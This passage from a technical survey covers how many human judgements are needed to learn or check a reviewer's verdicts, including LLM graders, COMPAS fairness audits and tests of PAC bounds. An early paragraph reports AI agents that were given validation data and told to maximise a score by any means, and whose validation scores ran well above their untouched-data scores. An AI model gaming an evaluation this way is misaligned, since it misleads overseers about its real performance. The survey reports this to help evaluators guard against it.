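*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting argument to AI systems that repeatedly revise themselves. Its method reveals only which proposed change it has accepted, if any, and divides the permitted failure probability among all possible histories of acceptances. The method was tested on classifying forest cover for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals a round. All the changes it accepted were real improvements, while up to 20.7% of those accepted by other methods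 were not. The final system performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

Reusing a holdout often does less harm than it could in the worst case. Bertran and colleagues note that heavily reused benchmarks have mostly remained informative. But when the researchers gave AI agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A bank that has an agent tune its grader should therefore keep the holdout where the agent can't read it.

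### Letting a language model share the reviewing

A language model can grade thousands of answers, while the officer has time for perhaps a hundred. Kim's two-stage design combines their marks to estimate an average, such as the share of answers the officer would pass. The model grades all N answers, and the officer marks a random n of them. In the simplest version, the estimate is the model's pass rate on all N answers plus the average difference between the officer's marks and the model's on those n. If the model passes 90% of 2,000 answers, and the officer passes two fewer than the model in a random sample of 65, the estimate is 90% − 2/65, or about 87%.

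The number of officer reviews depends on R², the squared correlation between the model's marks and the officer's, which is 0 if the model's marks are no help and 1 if they determine the officer's exactly. To match the precision of n* officer marks used alone, the bank needs

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

For n* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.70, this gives 65 reviews. The number never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, no matter how many answers the model grades.

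The bank has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the bank will plan too few reviews. If R² were 0.5, the 65 reviews would be equivalent to only about 126 officer marks instead of 200. Kim also shows how to assign more reviews to the kinds of answer that the model grades badly. With 500 answers of a kind where R² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3, the officer needs to mark 33 of the first and 61 of the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 in a uniform sample.

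Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that R² is at most 0.5 when the grader agrees with people at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated system gives a good answer. Such a grader can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it grades. They also show that no unbiased method can do better from the same random samples of binary marks.

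In the loan example, the officer passes 92% of answers, so this limit applies to a grader that agrees with the officer 92% of the time. Its mistakes are as common as the failures it is supposed to find, at 8% of answers each. How much the grader saves depends on which mistakes it makes.

| Grader | Agreement with the officer | R² | Fewest officer marks to match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 92% | 0 | 200 |
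| Misses half the failures and wrongly fails as many good answers | 92% | 0.21 | 158 |
| Catches every failure but wrongly fails another 8% of answers | 92% | 0.46 | 109 |
| Catches every failure but wrongly fails another 3% of answers | 97% | 0.70 | 59 |

For the first grader, R² is 0 because its marks never vary. The last grader, which is close to Kim's example, has to agree with the officer 97% of the time. In the preprint, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) also prove that R² for any grader better than chance can't exceed the share of failures the grader catches. A grader that catches 30% of failures therefore reduces the officer's work by at most 30%.

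On two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible saving was less than half, except when leading models of the time graded a much weaker one. The theorem's limit depends on how the grader compares with the system it grades, so it remains if both improve together. But it doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when the bank has enough data to train a specialised grader.

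A correction that works for one classifier may not work for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to report how they collected the human labels used for a correction, and not to share one set of labels between models without a specific justification.

### Sending doubtful cases to the officer

The two-stage design estimates an average, but the bank may need a mark for each answer. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let a model grade only the cases it is confident about. The bank could send the other cases to the officer.

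To choose the confidence threshold, the bank needs officer marks that it has not used to tune the grader. As in the method of Candès and colleagues, it starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it step by step, and again it needs no union bound. Here, the upper limit on the model's disagreement with the officer is calculated only from cases above the threshold, and the guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution rather than one finished batch. With a target of 10% at 95% confidence, two mistakes on 61 cases above the threshold are acceptable, but five on 90 are not.

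Jung and colleagues tested their method on choices between two texts rather than pass/fail marks. They estimated each model's confidence by having it simulate several human annotators and measuring how much the simulated answers agreed. Cheaper models graded first, and uncertain cases went to stronger ones. The target for summaries was 90% agreement with people. The models graded 55.7% of cases and met that target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. At that rate, the officer would still mark about 443 of every 1,000 answers.

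The guarantee concerns overall agreement, so it has the same weakness as a single error rate. When the officer passes 92% of answers, a model that confidently passes everything meets a 90% target and sends no answers to the officer. The bank should set the permitted disagreement well below the failure rate, or choose separate thresholds for predicted passes and predicted fails. It also can't use the pass rate on the confident cases as the classifier's overall pass rate. Dorner and colleagues warn that if a grader abstains more often on answers of a certain quality, leaving out the abstentions biases the evaluation.

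## Human auditors of a criminal-risk score: a theorem and its experiment

The bank's problem is a simpler version of one that Telukunta and Nadendla posed in 2022 about COMPAS, a tool that courts in Florida use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which designed the tool, replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Two research teams then proved that if the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can meet both standards.

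Telukunta and Nadendla responded by letting auditors use their own standards. An auditor sees a defendant's details and the tool's output, and judges only whether the output is fair. As in the bank's case, a learner then predicts the auditor's other verdicts.

*On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (2020) introduced the idea of judging each output by what the person deserves rather than by how the system treats other people. Telukunta and Nadendla (2021) developed it with simulated auditors in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*. One of their examples is an auditor who would grant a loan to anyone with cleared debts and reasonably valuable collateral. The 2022 paper added data from real people and a theorem about sample size.

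### The latent assessment model

The 2022 paper calls its account of the auditor the latent assessment model. It is the comparison model from the loan example with the labels reversed, so that 1 means a fail:

s = 1 if the distance between g(x) and f(x) is at least τ, and 0 otherwise

The acceptability function a is therefore 1 − s, except that an output exactly τ away from the auditor's own answer now fails. If τ is 2 on COMPAS's ten-point scale and the auditor would give a defendant a 7, the auditor calls a 6, 7 or 8 fair and anything else unfair. Telukunta and Nadendla assume the learner knows how the auditor measures distance, but doesn't know f or the tolerance τ, which they write as ε.

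The model connects an auditor's verdicts to standard definitions of fairness. If the auditor gives similar defendants scores at most 1 point apart, and every output of the tool is less than 2 points from the auditor's score, then the tool's scores for similar defendants are less than 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points apart. The paper has comparable results for fairness between groups, under a further assumption about how smoothly the probabilities change. These results all require the auditor to pass every output, whereas a PAC guarantee allows exceptions, which may fall mostly on one group. If a loan officer and the software disagree on 10% of applications, their approval rates for a group that makes up a fifth of applicants could differ by 50 percentage points.

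### What is wrong with Theorem 1

The theorem concerns a learner that estimates both hidden rules, the auditor's f and the tool's g, from samples. Call the estimates f̂ and ĝ. Telukunta and Nadendla want to show that f and g are within a distance ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They divide ε into three smaller distances, ε_g, ε_f and ε_ncf, and their proof rests on this inequality:

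Pr[d(g, f) < ε] ≤ Pr[d(g, ĝ) < ε_g] + Pr[d(f, f̂) < ε_f] + Pr[d(f̂, ĝ) < ε_ncf]

The proof needs a lower bound to show that a probability is at least 0.95, but this inequality gives an upper bound. If each probability on the right is 0.9, the inequality shows only that the one on the left is at most 2.7, which is true of every probability. With more than two possible answers, the inequality can also be false. For example, if f and g both give a defendant a 5 while the estimates are 1 and 10, the left side is 1 for that defendant and, with small distances, the right side is 0.

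The proof then requires the right side to exceed 1 − δ. If δ_g, δ_f and δ_ncf are the probabilities that the three steps fail, this becomes

δ_g + δ_f + δ_ncf < 2 + δ

At δ = 0.05, each of the three steps could fail with probability 0.6 and the condition would still hold, since the total of 1.8 is less than 2.05. Suppose an auditor rejects 99% of the tool's outputs and both estimates are perfect. The first two steps never fail and the third fails 99% of the time, so the total is 0.99 and the condition holds. But f and g are close on only 1% of defendants, rather than 95%.

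No sample size could fix this, because f and g exist before anyone collects a sample. The auditor's acceptance rate is how often f and g are close. More judgements can improve the estimate of that rate but can't raise it.

The theorem does not give a number of judgements either. The required sample is the larger of N_f and N_g, the numbers needed to learn f and g, and the paper leaves both to existing PAC bounds. The theorem includes neither the VC dimension nor the noise rate, so it is the same for a list of required conditions and a neural network, and for a careful and a careless auditor. It also presents this sample size as necessary, but the usual PAC upper bounds show only that a number of judgements is sufficient.

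### A corrected version

A correct theorem can use the same three steps. With two possible answers, let D(u, v) be the probability that rules u and v give different answers to a new case. If f agrees with f̂ on a case, f̂ agrees with ĝ, and ĝ agrees with g, then f must agree with g. So f and g can differ only where at least one of those three pairs differs, which gives a triangle inequality:

D(f, g) ≤ D(f, f̂) + D(f̂, ĝ) + D(ĝ, g)

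Suppose the three terms on the right are at most ε_f, ε_ncf and ε_g, except with probabilities δ_f, δ_ncf and δ_g over the samples. By the union bound, f and g disagree on a fraction of at most ε_f + ε_ncf + ε_g of cases, except with probability at most δ_f + δ_ncf + δ_g. The three failure probabilities must therefore add up to at most δ, not 2 + δ. The same argument works for numerical scores, using distances, because f(x) and g(x) can be far apart only if at least one of the three gaps between them is large.

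Suppose the bank uses this result to show that the officer would fail at most 10% of the software's answers, and that both rules are conjunctions. It could allow errors of 0.06 for f, 0.01 for g and 0.03 for the disagreement between the estimates, with failure probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. By the finite-class formula, learning f takes 242 judgements. Learning g takes 1,560 of the software's answers but no work from the officer, and the bank can compare the two estimates on unmarked applications.

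But the bank can estimate an acceptance rate without learning either rule. If the officer marks 61 random answers and fails at most two, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%.

Learning f and g is worthwhile if the bank wants to predict individual marks without seeing the software's answers. The bound then no longer includes the comparison between the two estimates. With the earlier split of the error into 0.09 for f and 0.01 for g, and failure probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, the bank needs 158 judgements, only 18 more than if it could see the software's answer before each prediction.

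### The experiment with 400 crowd workers

Telukunta and Nadendla used real human data from an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College, who had compared COMPAS with untrained people. Dressel and Farid randomly selected 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's data and divided them into 20 sets of 50. Each of 400 crowd workers read short descriptions of the defendants in one set and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years.

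Telukunta and Nadendla trained three standard types of model to predict the workers' answers. Logistic regression, which fits a linear rule, performed best. It was more than 80% accurate for 249 of the 400 workers, which they present as validation of their PAC guarantees.

The workers, however, gave their own predictions instead of judging whether an output was fair, so the models learned f directly from its values. The paper acknowledges this substitution and makes it for practical reasons. A worker's prediction shows whether they would judge COMPAS's output fair only if seeing that output would not have changed the prediction.

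The baseline for predicting verdicts would also be different. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. If the participants had passed the tool's output exactly when they agreed with it, a function that always predicts a pass would have been right 69.2% of the time.

The experiment also did not vary the number of judgements. Each worker gave 50, so the results can't show how quickly the error falls with more judgements, which is what a sample-size theorem describes. Under the earlier formulas, 50 judgements guarantee little, even for the modest class of 59,049 conjunctions on ten features.

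| Assumption, with 95% confidence | Error that 50 judgements guarantee |
|---|---|
| One worker, and some rule fits every answer | 0.28 |
| All 400 workers at once, and some rule fits each of them | 0.40 |
| One worker, and no rule need fit | 0.77 above the best rule's error |

Guaranteeing 80% accuracy for one perfectly consistent worker would take 70 judgements. The real workers were probably less consistent. When Telukunta and Nadendla grouped defendants with similar descriptions, most workers gave the same answer throughout a group in 80% to 90% of the groups, but none did so in every group. Some workers may have reacted to details the grouping ignored, such as a defendant's exact age. If the learner isn't given those details either, no rule will fit all 50 answers, and the last row of the table applies.

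The models may well have done better than these worst-case bounds. But the reported accuracy is hard to interpret, because the paper does not state whether the models were tested on answers held out from training. If ten of each worker's answers had been held out, a model would have needed at least nine right to exceed 80%, and nine out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. Even if every model's true accuracy were only 70%, about 60 of the 400 would exceed 80% on such a test by luck.

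Each worker may also not have followed a single rule throughout. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) points out that Dressel and Farid told the workers after every answer whether it was right. A worker who learned from this feedback would have followed one rule at the start and another at the end, which breaks the condition that a judge's rule stays the same.

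Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without feedback. On the same kind of data, accuracy was 64% with feedback and 62% without. When they asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested, accuracy was 83% with feedback and 60% without. Feedback can therefore change people's answers a lot, but the two-point difference on the first data suggests it may have mattered less for the data Telukunta and Nadendla used.

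The experiment does support the decision not to assume a standard definition of fairness. Among the workers whose answers logistic regression predicted well, 90.5% satisfied none of the paper's three group definitions with respect to race, and 64.5% satisfied none with respect to gender. With only 50 defendants per worker, though, some of these failures could be due to chance.

### Asking about pairs of defendants

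Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, also wanted people to define fairness for themselves, but asked them to compare defendants. They showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether the two should receive the same treatment. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record, but not whether the person had reoffended. Together they said 1,432 times that a pair should be treated equally.

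Jung and colleagues use these answers to train a new classifier that predicts reoffending as accurately as possible while respecting the student's instructions. Unlike an auditor's verdicts, the answers are not used to predict what the student would say about the next pair. The setting γ is how far apart the predicted probabilities for a pair may be before the difference counts as a violation, and η limits the average size of the violations.

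A judgement about a pair also reveals less about each person than a pass or fail does. A classifier that labels everyone low-risk and one that labels everyone high-risk both treat every pair equally. The learner can't use the students' answers to choose between them, so it also needs records of who reoffended.

The students' instructions differed widely in how much they raised the classifier's error. Without any instructions, the best classifier was wrong on 32% of defendants, and the most demanding instructions raised this to 50%, no better than guessing. Error generally rose with the number of instructions a student gave (correlation about 0.69). But among students who gave about 16 instructions, error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points, so which pairs they chose also mattered. When Jung and colleagues pooled all the instructions, they could bring the error back to its lowest level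 by allowing about a quarter of them to be violated.

Unlike Theorem 1, their generalisation bound includes the VC dimension. It limits the gap between the average violation on the pairs people judged and on new pairs. Standard VC arguments do not apply directly, because the same person can appear in several pairs and the final classifier can be a random mixture of rules. The proof shows that a mixture of a limited number of rules can approximate any such classifier, then uses Sauer's lemma to count these smaller mixtures.

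For linear rules on ten features, the theorem requires about 7 billion people and 190 million judged pairs to keep the gap below 0.10. The study had 5,829 people and 50 pairs per student. Up to logarithmic factors, the required numbers grow with 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted gap multiplies them by about 16. Jung and colleagues report results only for the data they used in training, because they considered their behavioural questions separate from generalisation. Their experiment therefore does not show how many pairs a real application would need.

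### Later work by the same group

In their 2023 paper, Telukunta and Nadendla constructed the verdicts that the first experiment lacked, for the same 400 workers. They recorded a disagreement wherever a worker's prediction differed from COMPAS's, and assumed that the workers had seen the tool's output. They used these disagreements to estimate how fairly each worker thought COMPAS treated different groups. They did not use them to predict further verdicts, and the paper has no sample-size bound.

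Where disagreements do not determine a fairness measure exactly, the paper derives lower and upper bounds and uses their midpoint as the estimate. For the three measures tested, these estimates were off by an average of about 12 to 17 percentage points. Some true values fell outside their bounds, most often for the measure of how many cases the tool misses. A reversed inequality is the likely explanation. If the tool catches at least 70% of the people a worker considers high-risk, it misses at most 30%, but the paper's formula would make 30% the minimum.

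The bounds describe proportions in the data, so they must hold whatever the workers were thinking. This rules out Telukunta and Nadendla's suggestion that violations of the bounds may arise because people do not follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

The group's next study, *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, collected new opinions. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to rate a program that predicts whether a donor kidney offered to a patient will be accepted. They kept the responses of 75 participants. Each participant saw ten tables, with one donor and ten possible recipients per table, and rated the program's fairness from 1 to 7.

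The hidden rule had also changed, from an unrestricted f to one in which each participant weighs six standard fairness measures, with a single set of weights for the whole group. This makes the learning problem much smaller, because six weights that add up to 1 leave only five numbers to estimate. It also brings back the assumption that the 2022 paper had tried to avoid, that people's sense of fairness fits existing formulas. The largest weight, between 0.38 and 0.48, went to a measure of whether the program's predictions match surgeons' decisions equally often in each group.

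This study varied the sample size only in simulation. Raising the number of participants from 25 to 100, or the number of tables from 5 to 15, barely improved the fit. But the simulated participants had random preferences, and no single set of weights can match people who want different things, however many of them there are. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many judgements it takes to learn one person's rule.

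Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, used a similar survey for a tool that US transplant surgeons already use. The tool predicts how long a patient would wait for another kidney and the patient's chance of dying before getting one. The 83 participants whose answers they kept considered the tool fair with respect to gender and race but unfair with respect to age. In both kidney studies, each rating covers a table of ten recipients, so researchers cannot tell from a low score which predictions the participant would have failed.

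## Testing the bounds by experiment

To test a sample-size bound, an experimenter has to vary the number of judgements and measure the true error at each size. The COMPAS experiment did not vary the number. Such a test can measure how far the bound overestimates the number of judgements needed in particular cases. A proved upper bound holds whenever its conditions do, so errors below it don't show that it is tight. They also don't show that fewer judgements are always enough, because the bound covers every distribution of applications and an experiment tries only a few.

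### A threshold with an exact answer

The earlier example of evenly spread scores and a hidden threshold needs no simulation. The learner sets its own threshold at the lowest approved score, so all its mistakes are wrong refusals. After m random judgements, its chance of missing the target of ε = 0.10 is 0.9ᵐ, so 29 judgements are enough at δ = 0.05. The general formula of Blumer and colleagues, with a VC dimension of 1, gives 562 judgements.

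Most of the difference comes from the approximations in the general proof. The general formula also covers any learner that fits the judgements, but this explains little of it. A learner that always happened to pick the worse end of the gap between the highest refused score and the lowest approved one would need 35 judgements. One that picks the middle of the gap needs 14, if the true threshold is well inside the scale. The even spread of scores does not make the task unusually easy, because only the ranking of the scores matters. Any other continuous distribution also gives 29.

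The same example shows why a test should count how often the error exceeds the limit instead of averaging the error. After m judgements the learner's average error is about 1/(m + 1), so nine judgements bring it down to 10%. But 39% of samples of that size leave an error above 10% (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39), far more than the permitted 5%.

### A simulation, step by step

For most classes there is no such formula, and the experimenter has to simulate. With the conjunctions of the loan example, the steps are:

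1. Plant a known rule, such as "approve applicants who have cleared earlier debts and have collateral".
2. Draw m applications at random from a chosen distribution and label them with the planted rule.
3. Flip each label with probability η.
4. Fit the conjunction that disagrees with the fewest labels.
5. Measure its true error by comparing it with the planted rule on all 1,024 applications, weighted by how common they are.
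6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with 1,000 fresh samples and find the 95th percentile, the error that only 50 of the runs exceed.

The number of judgements actually needed is the smallest m that brings this percentile down to ε. If there are too many possible inputs to check, a large fresh set with unflipped labels can replace the exact comparison.

Without noise, some of the answers can be calculated exactly and used to check the program. Suppose each feature is present in half of the applications, independently of the others. The learner starts with every possible condition, so at first it refuses everyone. It then deletes each condition that an approved applicant fails.

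| Conditions in the planted rule | Share of applicants approved | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9 |
| One | 50% | 20 |
| Two | 25% | 42 |
| Three | 12.5% | 52 |
| Four or more | 6.25% or less | 0 |

The finite-class formula gives 140 judgements in every row. No judgements are needed in the last row because refusing everyone already has an error below 0.10. An experimenter who planted only long rules would therefore conclude that the bank can learn the officer's policy without any judgements.

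### Varying one quantity at a time

Plotting the 95th percentile against m on logarithmic axes shows how error depends on m. An error proportional to 1/m gives a straight line with slope −1, and one proportional to 1/√m gives a slope of −1/2. In the threshold example, doubling m from 29 to 58 cuts the 95th percentile from 9.8% to 5.0%, so the slope is close to −1.

An experiment may show little effect from the VC dimension. Going from 10 features to 20 doubles the dimension of conjunctions and raises the bound from 140 to 250. But with two planted conditions and evenly mixed features, the exact number of judgements needed rises only from 42 to 48, because each approved applicant eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant conditions, however many there are. The number grows in proportion to the VC dimension under distributions like those in the lower-bound proofs, where a judgement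 on one rare type of applicant gives no information about the others.

An experiment can test the effect of noise by checking whether the number of judgements grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)² as η increases. This expression grows by a factor of 2.25 between η = 0.2 and 0.3, and by a factor of 4 between 0.3 and 0.4. The direct-comparison bound grows by nearly the same factors, 2.4 and 4.1. The comparison should not start at η = 0, because between 0 and 0.1 the bound grows by a factor of 2.5 while the expression grows by a factor of only 1.56.

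Noise also makes it harder to notice a faulty optimiser, the part of the program that searches for the best rule. One check is to compare the fitted rule with the planted rule, which belongs to the class. The fitted rule should never disagree with more labels than the planted rule does. If it disagrees with more, the optimiser has missed a better rule, and adding judgements may not reduce the error.

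With too few runs, an experiment can make an inadequate sample size look sufficient. Suppose a sample size misses the target in 10% of runs, twice the permitted rate. An experiment with 20 runs has a 39% chance of showing at most one miss, which is within the permitted 5%. With 1,000 runs, the measured share of misses is usually within 1 or 2 percentage points of the true one. The experimenter should also try several planted rules and distributions and report the worst result, since an average over mostly easy cases can hide failures on hard ones.

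### Neural networks and the 1/m rate

Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, tested whether the average error of small neural networks falls faster than the 1/m rate of the VC bounds, where m is the number of training examples. A conference version, *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, describes the design. In the simplest task, the network received 50 inputs of 0 or 1 and had to output 1 if more than half were 1. A second version used real numbers between 0 and 1, and the network had to output 1 if their sum exceeded 25. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each sample size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20, and tested each network on 2,048 new examples.

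With real-valued inputs, the average error closely followed a 1/m curve (r² = 0.996, compared with 0.943 for an exponential curve). With yes/no inputs it fell exponentially, although the VC dimension was the same. The same contrast appeared in a harder pair of tasks, where the network had to detect whether the last of its 26 inputs disagreed with the majority of the others. One theory predicted exponential learning if there was a gap between zero error and the next lowest error a network could have. Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence of such a gap.

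Cohn and Tesauro compared their results with two upper bounds, and all the average errors were below both. At these sample sizes, they were certain to fall below the bound from Blumer and colleagues' formula. Linear rules on 50 inputs have a VC dimension of 51, for which the formula gives about 1,510 examples even for ε = 1, a target that every function meets. The bound by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth was much closer, and with real-valued inputs the measured errors were within a small constant factor of it. But that bound is strictly for learners that make the best possible use of their examples, and Cohn and Tesauro did not know whether their training method did. The shapes of the curves show that the 1/m rate is realistic for some ordinary problems and too pessimistic for others.

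Cohn and Tesauro averaged over 20 to 40 runs and did not report percentiles, so their experiment provides little information about the failure probability δ. They also discarded networks that failed to fit their training examples, which removed 3.8% and 7.7% of the runs on the two simple tasks and 13% on the harder task with yes/no inputs. This was fair for the comparison because the bounds apply only to learners that fit the examples, but a bank whose training program sometimes fails would still have to deal with the failures.

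### Predicted sample sizes in software and language models

The formula for conjunctions has had a much larger test in software engineering. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) used it to decide when to stop testing a program with random inputs. Each test corresponds to an application, and each statement in the program is a yes/no feature that records whether the test ran it. A conjunction lists which statements always run and which never do. A program with n statements has 3ⁿ conjunctions, and the finite-class formula converts this count into a number of tests.

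One example is a program that classifies triangles and has 16 blocks of code. At ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 199 tests. After three random tests, the learner's only mistake was to conclude that the line for equilateral triangles never runs. Only one random triangle in 100 is equilateral, so the error was 1%, well within the 10% target. The first equilateral triangle appeared in test 112.

Walkinshaw and colleagues then took 7,198 Java classes, which are units of code, from 110 open-source projects. For each class, they compared running the predicted number of tests with running twice as many, using 10 random seeds. In 99.7% of classes, the median share of statements covered rose by no more than 10 percentage points when they doubled the tests. The 22 exceptions were mostly larger, with a median of 129 statements compared with 14 for the rest.

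Walkinshaw and colleagues also used 2,400 runs of a self-driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator. For 32 files of code, at ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gave sample sizes between 248 and 1,198 runs. They drew 50 random samples of the predicted size for each file. The samples typically covered the same share of statements as all 2,400 runs, except in one file, where the difference was one percentage point.

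These results support the formula as a stopping rule, but they don't show how much it overestimates the number of tests needed, because nobody tried fewer. Coverage also differs from PAC error. If half of a program's statements run in only one test in 10,000, missing them halves coverage but adds just 0.0001 to the error. The 22 exceptions are therefore compatible with the theorem, and the 99.7% doesn't directly measure its guarantee.

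Ozaki and colleagues trained decision trees to predict which pronouns BERT-based language models choose. They calculated sample sizes from a PAC bound that allows up to k training mistakes. At ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the sizes ranged from 124 sentences, for three questions and no mistakes, to 546, for 18 questions and up to 15 mistakes. The average training error over 10 runs at each setting stayed below 0.2, which they call consistent with their theorem. But the theorem limits the error on new sentences, and they did not report that error. They could have measured it exactly, because their template produces only 360 different sentences. The test was also easy to pass at the largest sample size. If all sentences were equally likely, 546 draws would include about 281 of the 360, and a learner that memorised those and guessed the rest at random would have an error of about 11%, below the allowed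 20%.

The sample sizes are too small for large trees. Ozaki and colleagues count the trees with n questions about 22 features as n²². This gives one tree when n = 1, but there are at least 22. If we count every shape, choice of questions and set of answers for trees with 18 questions, the standard finite-class formula gives 456 sentences for a perfect fit, compared with their 321. A small part of that difference comes from an error in their proof, where they treat 1 as no larger than ε.

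### Formulas that give too few cases

The VC bounds overestimate the sample size needed, but some formulas in medical statistics underestimate it. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) tests a widely used formula for models that predict a patient's risk. The formula is meant to give the sample size at which the average calibration slope is 0.9. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a much lower one means that the predicted risks are too extreme, a sign of overfitting. For each setting, Pavlou and colleagues simulated 2,000 training samples and checked every fitted model on 100,000 new cases.

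The formula gives too small a sample when the model is good at telling patients who have the event from those who do not. The usual measure of this is the C-statistic, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who does not. Pavlou and colleagues report that the sample may have to be 20% larger at a C-statistic of 0.8, 50% larger at 0.85 and twice as large at 0.9.

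Samples large enough to reach the target on average still often produced poor models. With four predictors, a sample size that gave a median slope of 0.9 put only 54% of models in the acceptable range of 0.85 to 1.15. Raising that share to 80% required 2.7 times as many cases. With 18 or more predictors, the median target and the 80% target required similar sample sizes.

In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call the stricter criterion assurance. Their program, pmsims, looks for the smallest sample at which 80% of simulated models reach the target, which corresponds to δ = 0.2. They also applied several existing methods to three medical examples. For the first, with 10 predictors and an event in 6.3% of patients, the sample sizes for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000. Much of this spread comes from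 different targets, but two simulation programs with the same target, a calibration slope of 0.9 with assurance, gave 3,510 and 940. A simulated sample size therefore depends heavily on how the program generates its data, so the bank should try more than one way of generating it.

### Predicting the number from a learning curve

The bank can also use the judgements it already has. It trains on random subsets of increasing size, measures each learned function's error on a holdout set, and fits a curve to the results. The curve then shows how many judgements should be enough to reach the target. *Seer* (Kadie, 1995) did this with a program that learns decision trees, using records of hearing disorders. The fitted curve predicted 78.8% accuracy at 218 examples, very close to the measured accuracy. It also predicted that accuracy would not exceed 86.2% with any number of examples.

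The prediction depends on the shape of the learning curve. If error after m judgements follows a power law, proportional to 1/m^α, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many judgements, which is twice as many at α = 1, four times at α = 1/2 and 1,024 times at α = 0.1. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), error can fall exponentially instead when the learner chooses its examples, when a clear margin separates the two answers, or when there are K equally common cases, which gives an error of e^(−m/K). If the frequencies of the cases follow a power law, so does the learning curve. A bank that memorised marks on 1,024 equally common applications would halve the share it had not seen with every 710 judgements. If a few types were common and many were rare, progress would slow.

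In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) tested power-law predictions on chest X-rays. They trained simple classifiers on top of four image models to detect 21 conditions, with 10 repeats at each sample size. They fitted curves to the results from up to 50 positive cases and used them to estimate how many positive cases would raise the AUC (also called the C-statistic) to 0.9. The estimates ranged from 8 to more than a million, and some curves never reached 0.9.

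Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 cases are enough to forecast final performance, because their average prediction error fell quickly until about 50 to 100 cases. But each positive case came with five negative ones, so 50 cases meant 300 labelled images. If the officer fails 2% of answers, the bank would need about 2,500 random judgements to find 50 failures. The experiment also could not check forecasts of performance at a million cases made from only 50.

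Some learning curves do not fit any simple formula. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured curves for many learning algorithms on up to 265 data sets, with 25 repeats. About 14% of the curves either rose significantly somewhere or did not show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 5.3% for logistic regression and 27.9% for a standard neural network. When power laws were fitted to the curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for these irregular curves as for the others.

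This is consistent with the PAC bounds, because error can rise for a while and still stay below a falling upper limit. But *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) notes that many researchers expect more data to always help, and cites a claim that error must start falling once the sample exceeds the VC dimension. A bank that sees its error rise after adding 50 judgements should check several random subsets before blaming the new judgements.

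The choice of formula matters most for predictions far beyond the data. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) fits logarithmic curves to the accuracy of classifiers for motion sensors, and tests how small a pilot study can be and still predict the rest of the curve. A rising logarithmic curve can fit the measured range well, but it eventually passes 100% accuracy, so the bank can't use it to predict how many judgements a very small ε requires.

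### Measuring an effective VC dimension

A learning curve can also be converted into a VC dimension. In theory, a class's dimension determines a worst-case curve. *Quantifying the Value of Constructive Induction, Knowledge, and Noise Filtering* (2026) defines the effective dimension as the d whose worst-case curve best matches the measured one. For the hearing disorders, Kadie obtained 0.559, after allowing for noise and for the number and frequency of the diagnoses. True VC dimensions are whole numbers, so a value of 0.559 means only that learning was faster than the worst case for even a class of dimension 1.

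In the threshold example, the true dimension is 1, but solving for d in the term of Blumer and colleagues' formula that contains it, with 29 judgements, gives an effective dimension of about 0.05. An effective dimension depends on the class, the learner and the distribution, so the bank can't reuse it for a different mix of applicants.

Another method measures how easily the class can fit arbitrary patterns. *Model Selection via the VC-Dimension* (2018) uses a version of it for regression models. The experimenter repeatedly draws two random groups of n cases and measures how much a model's error can differ between them. After doing this for several values of n, the experimenter chooses the d that makes the following curve fit the measured differences best, where c is a constant also estimated from the data:

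difference ≈ c × √((d/n) × log(2en/d))

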